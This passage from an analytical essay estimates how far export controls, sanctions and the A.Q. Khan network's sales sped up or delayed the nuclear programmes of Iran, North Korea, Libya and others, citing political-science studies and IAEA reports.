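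Khan blamed the slow progress of his Iranian and Libyan customers on their lack of infrastructure, trained staff and technical know-how, according to the political scientist Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. But Montgomery also blames the goods. Khan had stolen plans for a centrifuge that its European developers had already abandoned, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. Some of the parts he sold were used or broken.

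### Iran: nineteen years from drawings to enrichment

The useful milestone for Iran is its first enrichment of uranium in a full cascade, which it reported in April 2006. That was about nineteen years after it received its first centrifuge drawings and components, or nearly seventeen excluding the suspension of 2003 to 2006.

Iran spent most of this time getting individual machines to work. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iran told the IAEA that it concentrated on producing a working centrifuge from 1985 to 1997, and on building and testing more of them from 1997 to 2002. It ran a few tests with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002, and began running a cascade of ten machines in August 2003.

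Braun and Chyba cite a report that Iran had already assembled 500 working P-1s by 1995. By their figures for the machine's capacity, 500 could have made enough HEU for one bomb in two or three years. If the report is right, Iran had plenty of centrifuges but could not run them together. But the report fits badly with Iran's own account, in which its engineers were still trying to get a machine to work two years later. Iran had reasons to understate its progress, but inspectors have not shown that it ran a large cascade in the 1990s.

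Iraq's programme gives the best indication that Iran was missing in-person help from experts. Iraq began its centrifuge work in the year Iran received Khan's drawings, but it was testing a machine with uranium gas within three years, while Iran took about twelve. Wood and colleagues relate that Iraq had German centrifuge experts on hand and turned down an offer from Khan because it feared a sting operation.

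The nine-year difference is an upper limit on how long the poor designs and parts delayed Iran, because Iraq also spent heavily and had good contacts in German industry. Wood's co-author R. Scott Kemp, whom Montgomery cites, estimates that Pakistan needed six years to get Khan's complicated design working, while countries developing a simpler centrifuge on their own needed two on average. By that comparison, the choice of design alone added about four years.

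Against this, Union Carbide's engineers estimated that good centrifuge know-how would save a country of middling industrial capability five years. Subtracting the cost of the faults gives a rough net effect:

$$5 - 4 = 1 \text{ year gained}, \qquad 5 - 9 = -4 \text{ years, a loss}$$

Khan's sales probably saved Iran little or no time before 2006 and may have delayed it, but confidence in this is low. If Iran could never have built a centrifuge without outside know-how, the purchase made the whole programme possible. Iran also gained a design that it could eventually manufacture in large numbers. But it was slow to move beyond that design and, according to Montgomery, did not test a centrifuge based on a new one until 2009.

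### North Korea: a second route to fissile material

North Korea made better use of what it bought. The 1994 Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States, had frozen its plutonium programme, and centrifuges offered a way around the freeze. Khan reportedly said he began negotiating with North Korea in the 1980s but made no major shipments until the late 1990s. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he admitted sending designs, a few assembled centrifuges, some uranium gas and a list of the equipment needed to make thousands more centrifuges.

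By 2001 North Korean agents were looking for materials for about 4,000 centrifuges. They bought British-made aluminium tubes from a German company, with paperwork naming a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the customer. Western governments tracked the shipment, and Braun and Chyba say it got no further than Egypt. They count this as a success for export controls, but note that North Korea had advanced a long way before anyone discovered the programme.

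The interception did not stop North Korea's centrifuge programme. According to Montgomery, North Korea chose the P-2 centrifuge over the weaker P-1 and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Wood and colleagues reported that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged as of July 2008. But in November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site.

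That was about twelve years after the main transfers began. The plant may have been ready earlier, so twelve years is the longest the work could have taken. Without Khan, the work would probably have taken three to five years longer, which is how much time Union Carbide's engineers estimated know-how would save countries with strong or middling industry. Those figures are a reasonable guide for North Korea because it had already designed its plutonium reactors from published information about a British type, so it could probably have developed a centrifuge too. But applying them here is still a guess, since they were estimated in the 1960s for other countries.

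The centrifuge transfers gave North Korea a second source of fissile material and a potentially larger arsenal, but they did not bring forward its first fissile material or its first test. The CIA estimated that the country had separated enough plutonium for at least two weapons before the 1994 freeze, and its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

The transfers may have affected the plutonium programme indirectly. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had acknowledged an enrichment programme. The Agreed Framework then collapsed, and North Korea restarted its reactor in March 2003. The two governments had other quarrels, and the deal might have failed anyway. But if the dispute over enrichment ended the freeze on plutonium production, the purchase from Khan brought the first test closer before the centrifuges had produced any material for a bomb.

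### Whether outside help speeds up a programme

Political scientists disagree about how much this kind of help matters. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted twelve that had received "sensitive nuclear assistance", meaning that a capable supplier state had helped them design or build a weapon, given them a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped them build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. He then estimated how this help changed the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year (the hazard rate).

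With controls for wealth, industry, military rivalries and other factors, the estimated coefficient for assistance was 2.093. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, it was 1.478. In this kind of model, raising *e* to the power of the coefficient gives the ratio between the two hazard rates, with and without help:

$$e^{2.093} \approx 8.1, \qquad e^{1.478} \approx 4.4$$

Help was associated with a 711% higher hazard rate of acquiring nuclear weapons across all countries, and 338% higher among those with programmes. The second figure is more relevant here, because most countries in the larger group never tried to build a bomb. It is also very uncertain, as its standard error of 0.694 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to about 1,600%. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received this kind of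 help.

Kroenig's result is weak evidence about Khan's customers. He lists Iran, Libya and North Korea as recipients, but none of them had acquired a weapon by 2000, when his data end. The three successful recipients had help from governments, often in person. French firms built Israel's reactor and reprocessing plant while Israeli scientists trained in France, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan to help with an enrichment plant until it was fully working. Some of his coding is also generous. He counts Pakistan as assisted from 1974 because of a reprocessing plant that France never finished. He also lists Egypt as a recipient, though his text uses it as an example of a country held back by a lack of help.

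Montgomery argues that help can slow a programme down. In a 2013 chapter, "Stop Helping Me", he found that countries that succeeded without assistance took less time than those that received it. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly objected that he counted Russia, Britain and France as unassisted, although they had all benefited from taking part in the wartime Allied programme or spying on it. Montgomery himself points out that weaker countries are more likely to seek help, and they would be slower anyway. Assistance could therefore enable countries to succeed that would otherwise have failed, and still leave the assisted group with a longer average time.

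Montgomery's evidence on the Khan network is stronger. *Ringing In Proliferation* had already concluded in 2005 that Iran, Libya and North Korea had not been able to cut their development times significantly. North Korea's later plant weakens that conclusion, but the records of Iran and Libya still support it. Montgomery also argues that Khan's designs slowed Pakistan, because Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue them. This argument relies on Kemp's two-year average for developing simpler centrifuges, which probably leaves out countries that tried and gave up.

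The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig's successful cases mostly involved governments that sent experts or built plants, while Khan mainly sold drawings and hardware. His network could supply the parts that controls had denied his customers, but it was a poor substitute for engineers sent by a government.

### The seizure of the BBC China

American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, according to Montgomery. They had penetrated the network so thoroughly that they could track parts from the factory that made them. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, repeats a 2008 New York Times report that the CIA paid Urs Tinner, his father and his brother up to $10 million. The Express Tribune article was written to defend Khan, so its own claims deserve caution.

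On 4 October 2003, in the Italian port of Taranto, officials searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound from Dubai to Libya. They removed five containers of centrifuge components, packed in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. The Malaysian police list includes more than 25,000 parts. The 2,208 casings on it were enough for about a fifth of the centrifuges Libya had ordered.

The search missed some of the cargo. Tahir told the police that the ship also carried aluminium castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier, and these went on to Libya. Two weeks later he arranged another delivery of Turkish electrical equipment through Dubai, which also arrived. Braun and Chyba report that Turkish motors and frequency converters were found on the BBC China only when it docked in Tripoli in March 2004.

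Intelligence agencies had been following the network for at least three years before the seizure, and without their information nobody would have known which ship to search. The Bush administration presented the seizure as an early success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement launched in May 2003 under which governments cooperate to stop suspicious cargoes. The initiative may have made it easier to get German and Italian help.

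Waiting let the agencies learn who the suppliers were, but it also gave the network three more years to trade. Montgomery considers the wait worthwhile, because Khan's customers used similar parts and each discovery made the others easier to detect. Knowing the design also helped to sabotage Iranian centrifuges. The North Korean case is less encouraging, because the country finished its plant even though American intelligence knew about the aluminium tubes.

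Tinner left SCOPE in October 2003, taking his computer's hard disk, and the next month CIA and MI6 officers asked Malaysia for help. Khan confessed in early 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Pakistan refused to let American or IAEA investigators interview him, and Malaysia refused them access to Tahir, whom it was holding. Police in South Africa raided a company called Tradefin, and Swiss police arrested a German engineer on a German warrant accusing him of taking $4.25 million to help Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. These measures broke up the network but could not recover designs that its customers had already copied.

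### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control goods in transit through their ports and make it a crime for private individuals to trade in such weapons technology. Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the resolution is legally binding on all UN members. It targeted the gaps the network had used, giving Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates the same basic duty as the countries that made the machine tools.

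Compliance is much harder to secure. Hobbs and Young point out that the resolution has no system for verification or enforcement, and that the committee overseeing it depends on governments' own reports, which are often inconsistent. Poorer states may have too few trained customs officers or licensing staff, and wealthier ones provide help only if a government asks for it.

Even a government with good laws depends on companies to notice suspicious orders. Rules on unlisted goods work only if the exporter suspects something, and SCOPE's staff had suspected nothing. Hobbs and Young cite a British government survey of more than 500 firms in which over half said the main barrier to understanding dual-use controls was that the rules did not seem relevant to them.

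## Libya: thirty years without a working plant

Libya tried for more than thirty years to acquire nuclear weapons, but as far as inspectors could tell, it never enriched any uranium. It had oil money and, from the mid-1990s, a steady supplier in Khan's network. But it had to buy almost everything abroad and often could not use what it bought. A UN embargo probably delayed its first complete centrifuges by three to six years. Libya's own weaknesses account for much of the remaining time.

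### Early purchases

After Muammar Gaddafi seized power in September 1969, his government first tried to buy a finished nuclear weapon. His deputy, Abdessalam Jalloud, approached China in 1970, according to the Libyan chapter of Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (2013). Libya reportedly asked India too. In the mid-to-late 1970s it helped finance Pakistan's programme, but seems to have got little in return beyond training for some of its staff.

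Libya founded an atomic energy agency in 1973. Braut-Hegghammer's chapter dates the decision to develop a weapon at home to the same year, when oil income was starting to accumulate. Libya later admitted that it had aimed for a weapon, but only from the mid-1980s onward, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), which gives the fullest chronology of the programme. The IAEA called much of Libya's account "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning that it could not confirm the account but had no credible evidence against it.

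Uranium was easy to get. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger. In 1977 the Soviet Union agreed to build a research centre at Tajoura, near Tripoli, with a 10-megawatt reactor that started up in 1981 under IAEA safeguards. Talks about two Soviet power reactors continued until 1985 without result. Between 1984 and 1990 scientists at Tajoura secretly irradiated several dozen small uranium samples and separated plutonium from two of them, which was the closest Libya came to making its own fissile material.

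A larger plutonium project stopped at the design stage. In 1986 engineers in another country designed a small reprocessing plant that could have recovered about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly more than the IAEA's threshold for a bomb. They knew the work was secret and the site would be hot and dry, but they did not know who the customer was. One government told the IAEA that it had licensed no such export to Libya. The drawings that reached Libya lacked the most sensitive parts, and Libya received no equipment. The project ended at the end of the 1980s.

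### Three attempts at centrifuges

In the early 1980s Libya hired a European expert to develop a centrifuge with local technicians. He left around 1992 without producing a working machine.

In January 1984, Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell centrifuge technology. Libya declined because it lacked the people and the industry to use it. They resumed contact in late 1989 and reached a deal in January 1991. Libya received some drawings and components but no complete machines, and its officials felt the information was not worth what they had paid.

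In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya over the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Libya told the IAEA that this embargo was the main reason the deal with Khan fell through. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and took delivery of some.

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive the programme and went back to Khan. The first P-1 machines arrived two years later. By October 2000 Libyan engineers had successfully tested a single machine, although an earlier IAEA report mentions only two successful tests, both in 2002. They then began installing three cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. Libya had received only 20 complete centrifuges, too few to fill even the two smaller cascades without more rotors. None of the cascades was complete when Libya decided in April 2002 to move the equipment to another site for security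 reasons.

Parts for the much larger P-2 order began arriving in quantity in December 2002, a year before Gaddafi gave the programme up.

### What inspectors found in the boxes

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004) describes what inspectors saw after the renunciation. The following inventory combines that report with the agency's later findings.

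| Item | What arrived | The most Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines, and most parts for 200 more except rotors and magnets | Tested single machines and began three cascades |
| P-2 centrifuges | Two complete machines, and many parts for 10,000 more but no rotating parts | Left the parts in unopened boxes |
| Uranium conversion plant | Modules for making uranium compounds and metal | Assembled modules and tested them without uranium |
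| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | Stored it |
| Weapon design | Documents, in late 2001 or early 2002 | Nothing, by its own account |

Libya's conversion plant shows how one missing piece could hold up the rest of the programme. Libya had no way to turn its ore concentrate into the hexafluoride gas that centrifuges need, so in 1984 it ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company. Libya said that the modules began to arrive in 1986, but the IAEA's follow-up report of August 2004 dates most of the delivery to 1994. The modules came without instructions, and the equipment for making hexafluoride never came. Most of the modules stayed in storage around Tripoli until 1998.

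Libya therefore had to ask Khan's network for the gas as well. It discussed buying 20 tonnes and received about 2. Uranium makes up roughly two-thirds of the weight of the gas, and at most 0.7% of this uranium was uranium-235:

$$2{,}000 \text{ kg} \times 0.68 \times 0.007 \approx 10 \text{ kg}$$

That is well below the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms, so even a perfect enrichment plant could not have made enough enriched uranium for a bomb from the gas Libya had.

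Judgments of the programme varied widely. Just after the renunciation in 2003, American officials said that Libya had "all necessary components in making a nuclear bomb". About two years later a US commission on intelligence called Libya "an inept bungler". Braut-Hegghammer rejected such labels at a workshop in 2012, arguing that Libya could have overcome several of its problems fairly quickly. But by 2016, after further research, she had concluded that the programme "never even got close". The inventory supports her later view, because the officials were describing what Libya had bought, most of which had never been switched on.

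### Refused goods and a weak state

One explanation for the failure is that suppliers would not sell Libya what it needed. In the 2013 chapter, Braut-Hegghammer writes that what Libya could find on the market largely determined the pace and direction of the work. Tighter regulation of nuclear trade and Gaddafi's foreign policy, including his support for terrorist groups, made buying harder during the 1980s. The gaps in the inventory fit this account, since Libya lacked the hexafluoride equipment, the rotors and the core of the reprocessing design, which a careful exporter would refuse first. However, the IAEA rarely found out why a particular sale had failed. Negotiations with a Belgian supplier and with the Soviet Union over conversion plants lapsed, and Libya's indecision may have been as much to blame as any refusal.

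Braut-Hegghammer is better known for the other explanation, that the Libyan state was too weak to run such a programme. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she argues that personalist dictators weaken institutions to keep power for themselves, and then lack the means to plan a complicated project or find out whether it is working. Iraq had the same problem, but Gaddafi went further and dismantled most state institutions during the 1970s. CISAC's summary of her research, *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, describes his attempt to create a "stateless state" as particularly damaging.

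Export controls do not easily explain the problems she describes. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the government could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. It relied on foreigners, including Egyptians who went on strike in 1977. Staff left expensive laboratory equipment in its packaging because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Tajoura reactor. Four students completed only three months of a year-long course abroad in fluorine chemistry, which Libya needed for making hexafluoride. The network later taught Libyans welding and computerised machining but, by Libya's account, never how to assemble or run a centrifuge.

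Khan's 1984 offer is the best test of the two explanations, because he was willing to sell and Libya turned him down. This strongly supports the weak-state explanation, at least for the 1980s.

But the two causes also made each other worse. R. Scott Kemp, who studied 21 centrifuge programmes, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that domestic institutions seemed to have held back only one or two countries, including Libya. He was generally sceptical of technology controls, but thought they could worsen such internal weaknesses.

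Export controls hurt a programme most when it has to buy everything, because any single refusal can stop it. Libya could not make the items it was refused, so it had to wait until someone else would sell them. In Pakistan and South Africa, each refusal delayed the work only for a while. Pakistan's engineers copied British inverters when Britain stopped selling them, and South Africa's engineers eventually made the compressor seals they could not import.

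Controls also prevented Libya from compensating for its weak institutions in the usual way, by buying a complete plant and hiring foreigners to run it. Libya had done roughly that with the Soviet reactor at Tajoura, which did run, but no government would sell it an enrichment plant on those terms. Khan's network offered a complete plant in pieces, and Libya was badly placed to assemble them or even to notice what was missing.

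A good objection to this argument is that refusing to sell Libya a part it could not have used did not delay its programme. Ten thousand more centrifuge casings, for example, would have gone unused. So the two causes reinforce each other mainly when suppliers refuse a whole plant, expert help, or the one component on which everything else depends.

Libya also fits poorly with Braun and Chyba's 2004 warning that trade among developing countries would cut the time needed to get a bomb and ultimately make export controls "moot". Through this trade, Libya got its first centrifuge working about three years after delivery, when a decade of its own research had produced none. But it was still a long way from a working plant when it ended the programme.

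### Why thirty years is not the delay

Supplier controls delayed Libya by less than thirty years. Even with willing suppliers, Libya could not have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb almost immediately, since by Union Carbide's estimates not even the United States could have done so. For long periods, such as the five years after Libya turned Khan down, the controls were also not the main obstacle.

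Union Carbide's estimate for the least industrialised countries, eight or nine years with outside help, is no better as a benchmark, because it assumes that a country would buy machines and hire advisers as soon as it could. Libya had the chance in 1984 and did not take it. Counted from about 1981, the estimate gives a date of 1989 or 1990, which would mean a delay of at least 13 years by the time the programme closed. But with the managers and institutions it had, Libya might never have produced enough HEU even in an open market, in which case the controls did not delay its bomb at all.

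The possible range for the milestone used in the other cases is therefore too wide to be useful. An earlier milestone, the delivery of the first complete centrifuges, gives a better answer. Libya made its deal with Khan in 1991, came under embargo in 1992, resumed contact with him in 1995 and received the centrifuges in 1997.

$$1995 - 1992 = 3 \text{ years}, \qquad 1997 - 1991 = 6 \text{ years}$$

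The estimated delay is three to six years, with a best guess of four. The best guess is below the midpoint because Libya was already unhappy with the deal and might have been slow to complete it anyway. Confidence in the range is moderate at best, perhaps 55%, because it depends on Libya's own explanation. Few documents survive for that explanation, and officials had an obvious reason to blame an embargo rather than themselves.

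The embargo was a punishment for the Lockerbie bombing, not a nuclear export control. Ordinary supplier controls affected Libya less directly. They left Khan as almost the only seller it could turn to, so it had no other supplier when his network closed.

### From secret talks to removal

Outside powers used the delay in Libya better than they had in Pakistan, though partly by accident. The Lockerbie sanctions delayed the centrifuges and also gave Gaddafi a growing reason to make a deal. Libya offered to discuss its nuclear programme with the United States as early as the 1990s, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, which draws on Braut-Hegghammer's interviews with Libyan officials.

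The decisive talks began in 2003. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) reconstructs them from interviews with nine former American, British and IAEA officials. In March, as the invasion of Iraq began, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, contacted British intelligence through a channel set up to deal with the Lockerbie bombing. At a meeting in April, Kusa admitted that Libya had violated almost every arms control treaty it had signed, but he wanted a sign of good faith before it disarmed. Stephen Kappes, who led the talks for the CIA, refused to offer anything until the United States could verify that the programmes were gone.

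Verification remained the main obstacle all summer. In September Gaddafi told Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file" but became angry at the idea of inspections. The seizure of the BBC China then gave the British and Americans proof that Libya was still buying centrifuge parts. A British officer confronted the Libyans with this evidence on 7 October, and they agreed to let in a technical team, which arrived on 19 October.

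Even then the Libyans concealed much of the nuclear work, until Kappes and his British counterpart showed them further evidence in November. In early December they admitted to a weapons programme and to having Khan's design. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

The United States removed Libya's nuclear equipment quickly. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) describes an American C-17 aircraft landing at the former Wheelus Air Base on the evening of 25 January 2004. By early March the United States had taken away the conversion plant, the centrifuges and associated sensitive equipment. Libya, Russia and the IAEA also signed a contract to send unused HEU reactor fuel to Russia. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) reports that within a year of the announcement, inspectors had visited ten sites that Libya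 had never declared.

### Why Gaddafi gave it up

Members of the Bush administration credited the threat of force. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said Gaddafi "decided he was going to come clean" once Bush had made clear how dangerous Gaddafi's position was (The Washington Times, 2004). The timing fits, since Libya approached Britain as the Iraq war started. Kappes thought the Libyans were also impressed by how quickly a small American force had overthrown the Taliban in Afghanistan.

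In an analysis published by the Center for American Progress, Ray Takeyh instead credited containment, sanctions and diplomacy. In *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*, Salama likewise stresses the years of isolation before the talks. Libya's offer in the 1990s is the best evidence for this view, because it came well before the Iraq war. Kappes himself told Bush that Libya needed investment in its decrepit oil industry, wanted access to Western education and, like the United States, had an enemy in Islamic extremism.

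Threats and sanctions may both have needed a change in American aims to work. *They Will Laugh At Us*, a study of the bargaining, argues that pressure could not work while the United States wanted to remove Gaddafi, because he gained nothing by complying. On this account, a deal became possible only after the United States dropped that goal.

Libya's leaders may not have known how badly the programme was going, so its failure may not have been one of their reasons for giving it up. Saif al-Islam and Matuq, who headed the programme in its last years, both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from the threshold of a weapon. She considers this clearly unrealistic. Both men had a motive to exaggerate what Libya had given up, and other officials told her that it had not been much of a programme. If the leaders did believe the estimate, they thought they were trading away a real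 chance of building a weapon.

Libya probably gave up its programme mainly because it wanted to end sanctions and its isolation. The Iraq war affected the timing, and the evidence from the ship BBC China made a partial confession impossible. According to Braut-Hegghammer, one faction in the regime wanted to keep the programme, but the faction that prevailed wanted to trade it for sanctions relief and Western support. Libya also sought a security guarantee but did not get one.

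Saif al-Islam said one of his father's greatest worries was that Western powers might back a popular uprising against him. In 2011 NATO did so, and Gaddafi fell. North Korean and Iranian officials have since cited his fate as a reason not to make the same bargain.

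## How long the delays were, what caused them and what they were used for

Supplier controls probably delayed Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq by two or three years each in their efforts to get enough fissile material for a first bomb. Libya never came close to that milestone, so its figure is for the delay to an earlier one, the delivery of its first complete centrifuges.

| Case | Time to the milestone | Benchmark without controls | Delay from controls | Confidence in the range | What outside powers did with the time |
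|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, uranium | 11 to 14 years from 1972 | 8 to 10 years | 1 to 6 years, best guess 2 or 3 | About 70% | Protested and cut aid, then put the war in Afghanistan first |
| Pakistan, plutonium | About 27 years from 1972 | 8 to 10 years | 5 to 20 years | Low | As above |
| South Africa | 10.5 years from 1969 | 6 to 9 years | 1 to 4 years, best guess 2 | About 65% | Protested over a test site, otherwise little |
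| Iraq | Not reached, projected at 12 to 15 years from 1981 | 8 to 11 years | 1 to 7 years, best guess 3 | About 60% | Little before 1990, then war and inspections |
| Libya, first centrifuges | 6 years from 1991 | Delivery soon after the 1991 deal | 3 to 6 years, best guess 4, from a UN embargo | About 55% | Kept up sanctions, then negotiated |

In the three uranium programmes, the best guess is that the delay was about a fifth of the total time. These three estimates are not independent, because they all use Union Carbide's estimates as a benchmark, and those were close to minimum times. If a programme in an open market needed two years more than Union Carbide's engineers thought, the delay would shrink to about a year in Iraq and to almost nothing in South Africa. An error that large is not very likely for Pakistan and Iraq, where a second benchmark gave similar dates, but there is no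 second benchmark for South Africa.

### Slower programmes after 1970

Programmes that began under controls generally took longer than earlier ones, as we would expect if controls slowed these countries. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts seven countries that launched weapons programmes before 1970. All seven got a bomb, in about seven years on average. Ten more countries have launched programmes since then. When he wrote, only three of them had succeeded, after about 17 years on average, while six had failed and Iran's programme was still going.

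Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, gives the duration of each programme, based on an existing dataset that he corrected in a few places. He counts from a government's decision to pursue a weapon until its first successful test, or until it had working weapons if it did not test. The averages for the successful programmes are:

$$\frac{3+4+6+6+9+15+10}{7} \approx 7.6, \qquad \frac{18+5+29}{3} \approx 17.3$$

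The early group is the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India, and the later group is Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. His average of "about seven" should therefore be closer to eight, but his other averages are sound.

The fall in the success rate is hard to explain by chance. If a programme's starting date made no difference, there would be about a 0.6% chance that all seven programmes that did not produce a bomb were among the ten that started later.

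The increase in duration is less certain. It rests on three countries, and without North Korea the later average is 11.5 years. It also depends on the choice of milestone. Hymans counts North Korea as successful only in 2009, because its 2006 test largely failed, and he counts Pakistan's 18 years up to 1990. But Pakistan had enough HEU for a bomb after 11 to 14 years, and North Korea probably had enough plutonium within 14. With those figures, the later average falls to 10 or 11 years. The early average also falls, to about six years, because India already had access to separated fissile material when it started. The gap between the two averages therefore shrinks from ten years to four or five.

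Even this smaller gap is longer than the two or three years that the case histories attribute to controls, so something else probably slowed the later programmes as well. Hymans thinks it was mainly bad management. A weapons programme needs many committed scientists and engineers who can settle technical questions among themselves. Since the mid-1960s, most governments seeking a bomb have been in developing countries, where the civil service is often weak and leaders can interfere as they like. Hymans argues that such leaders try to drive their scientists with threats and rewards, and that this leads to sloth, corruption and blame-shifting.

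He gives good reasons to doubt some other explanations. Wealth is a poor explanation, because China succeeded despite famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Experience is too, because the first three countries to get the bomb were working in a new field, while most of the later ones had run a research reactor for years before they began. His account of Iraq shows how management could waste time. In 1987 the head of the centrifuge team expected to need two years to get a first machine running, but told Hussein Kamel it would take one because he was afraid of him. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush the rotor cracked on its first test run.

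Hymans is too dismissive of the controls that came before the 1990s. He gives controls and inspections some of the credit for the slowdown, but says they became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after it began. Yet France cancelled Pakistan's reprocessing plant in 1978, and Iraq could not replace its bombed reactor in the 1980s. Controls on parts were the exception, and became effective only with the 1992 dual-use list.

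Management is also hard to measure, as Hymans admits. Anyone who judges it afterwards knows whether the programme succeeded, and can find blunders in most large projects. His explanation is still persuasive for Iraq and Libya, where participants describe the same faults.

### Was the technical barrier already gone?

R. Scott Kemp's scepticism about technology controls, which came up in the Libyan case, rests on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials.

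He told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering tools became good enough for centrifuges. His research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. Many or most developing countries could arguably match those resources today.

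If Kemp is right, controls on centrifuges should have caused little delay from the 1980s onward. The small effect of refused parts in Pakistan supports him. Iraq fits his view less well, because it had a modern centrifuge spinning within three years, with German help, but was still years from a working plant when the Gulf War began. Kemp's evidence is mainly about acquiring centrifuges, and a bomb also requires making them in quantity, supplying them with uranium gas and keeping a cascade running. Union Carbide's engineers thought those later steps would take most of the time.

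His sample also includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. They had strong industries, so their success is weak evidence of how a poorer country would do under an embargo.

Iran and North Korea went to great trouble to buy things they could supposedly have made. According to *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016), illicit buying by the state played a crucial role in the progress of both. A government cannot know beforehand that its own engineers will succeed, and a proven design is attractive even if it has faults. Buying could therefore have been a reasonable choice even if, as Kemp's defenders could argue, a simpler machine than Khan's might have served Iran better.

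Kemp and Hymans agree that export lists were not the main barrier. Hymans treats weak institutions as the general cause of the slowdown, while Kemp thinks they held back Libya and possibly Iraq. They disagree partly because they measure different things. A small, competent team can develop a centrifuge in a badly governed country, but building and running a plant takes a much larger organisation.

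### Programmes that never began

Hymans studied only programmes that governments had started. Controls may also deter governments from starting a programme, which leaves no delay to measure. If the deterred governments are the ones that controls would have hindered most, his sample understates the controls' effect.

Suppose that six governments want a bomb. Two have strong industry, two middling and two weak. All the figures here are invented.

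| Industry | Years needed in an open market | Years needed under controls | Delay | Do they start under controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 7 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Middling | 9 | 12 | 3 | Yes |
| Weak | 12 | 30 | 18 | No |

A historian can study only the four programmes that start, and finds an average delay of two years. The average for all six governments is more than seven:

$$\frac{1+1+3+3}{4} = 2, \qquad \frac{1+1+3+3+18+18}{6} \approx 7.3$$

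Comparing average durations with and without controls would be even more misleading. In an open market, all six programmes go ahead and take an average of 9.3 years. Under controls, only four go ahead, and they take an average of 10 years, so controls would appear to add only about eight months.

Nobody knows how many real governments belong in the bottom row. Union Carbide expected that countries like Egypt and Peru would never get centrifuges to work without American know-how, so the group could be large. But most governments without a bomb may not have wanted one. An estimate of two or three years is therefore reasonable for a government already committed to building a bomb, but it is probably too low as an average for every government that was tempted.

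The evidence for this kind of selection is better for sanctions, which punish a country for having a programme, for example by cutting off aid, whereas supplier controls withhold what the programme needs. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, sanctions had not stopped programmes already under way, but the threat of them had deterred other countries from starting.

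Countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection were the most likely to be deterred. Those that still tried for a bomb and suffered sanctions were mainly isolated, inward-looking regimes, which could better withstand them. South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern slightly less neatly, because both had begun work before they stopped. Miller's explanation still covers them if they began before the American threat of sanctions was credible.

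Nicholas Miller of Brown University counts nearly a dozen countries that began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple that have done so since. Hymans's list, which leaves out Taiwan, shows a similar drop, from eight new programmes in the same period to three in the following thirty years.

It is hard to tell how much of this drop sanctions caused. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978, just as the American threat of sanctions was becoming credible, so a government considering a bomb faced export controls and sanctions at once. But controls should deter countries with weak industry, while sanctions should deter countries with close ties to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan had capable engineers and relied heavily on the United States, so sanctions explain their restraint better than controls do.

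Miller's argument could also explain part of the slowdown Hymans found. If sanctions kept the more capable countries from trying, the average programme would take longer even if no individual programme had slowed. In the example above, if there are no supplier controls and the two strong countries drop out because of sanctions, the average rises from 9.3 years to 10.5. Badly run states dominate the later part of Hymans's list, perhaps partly because better-run states had too much to lose from sanctions.

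### Why some refusals cost more than others

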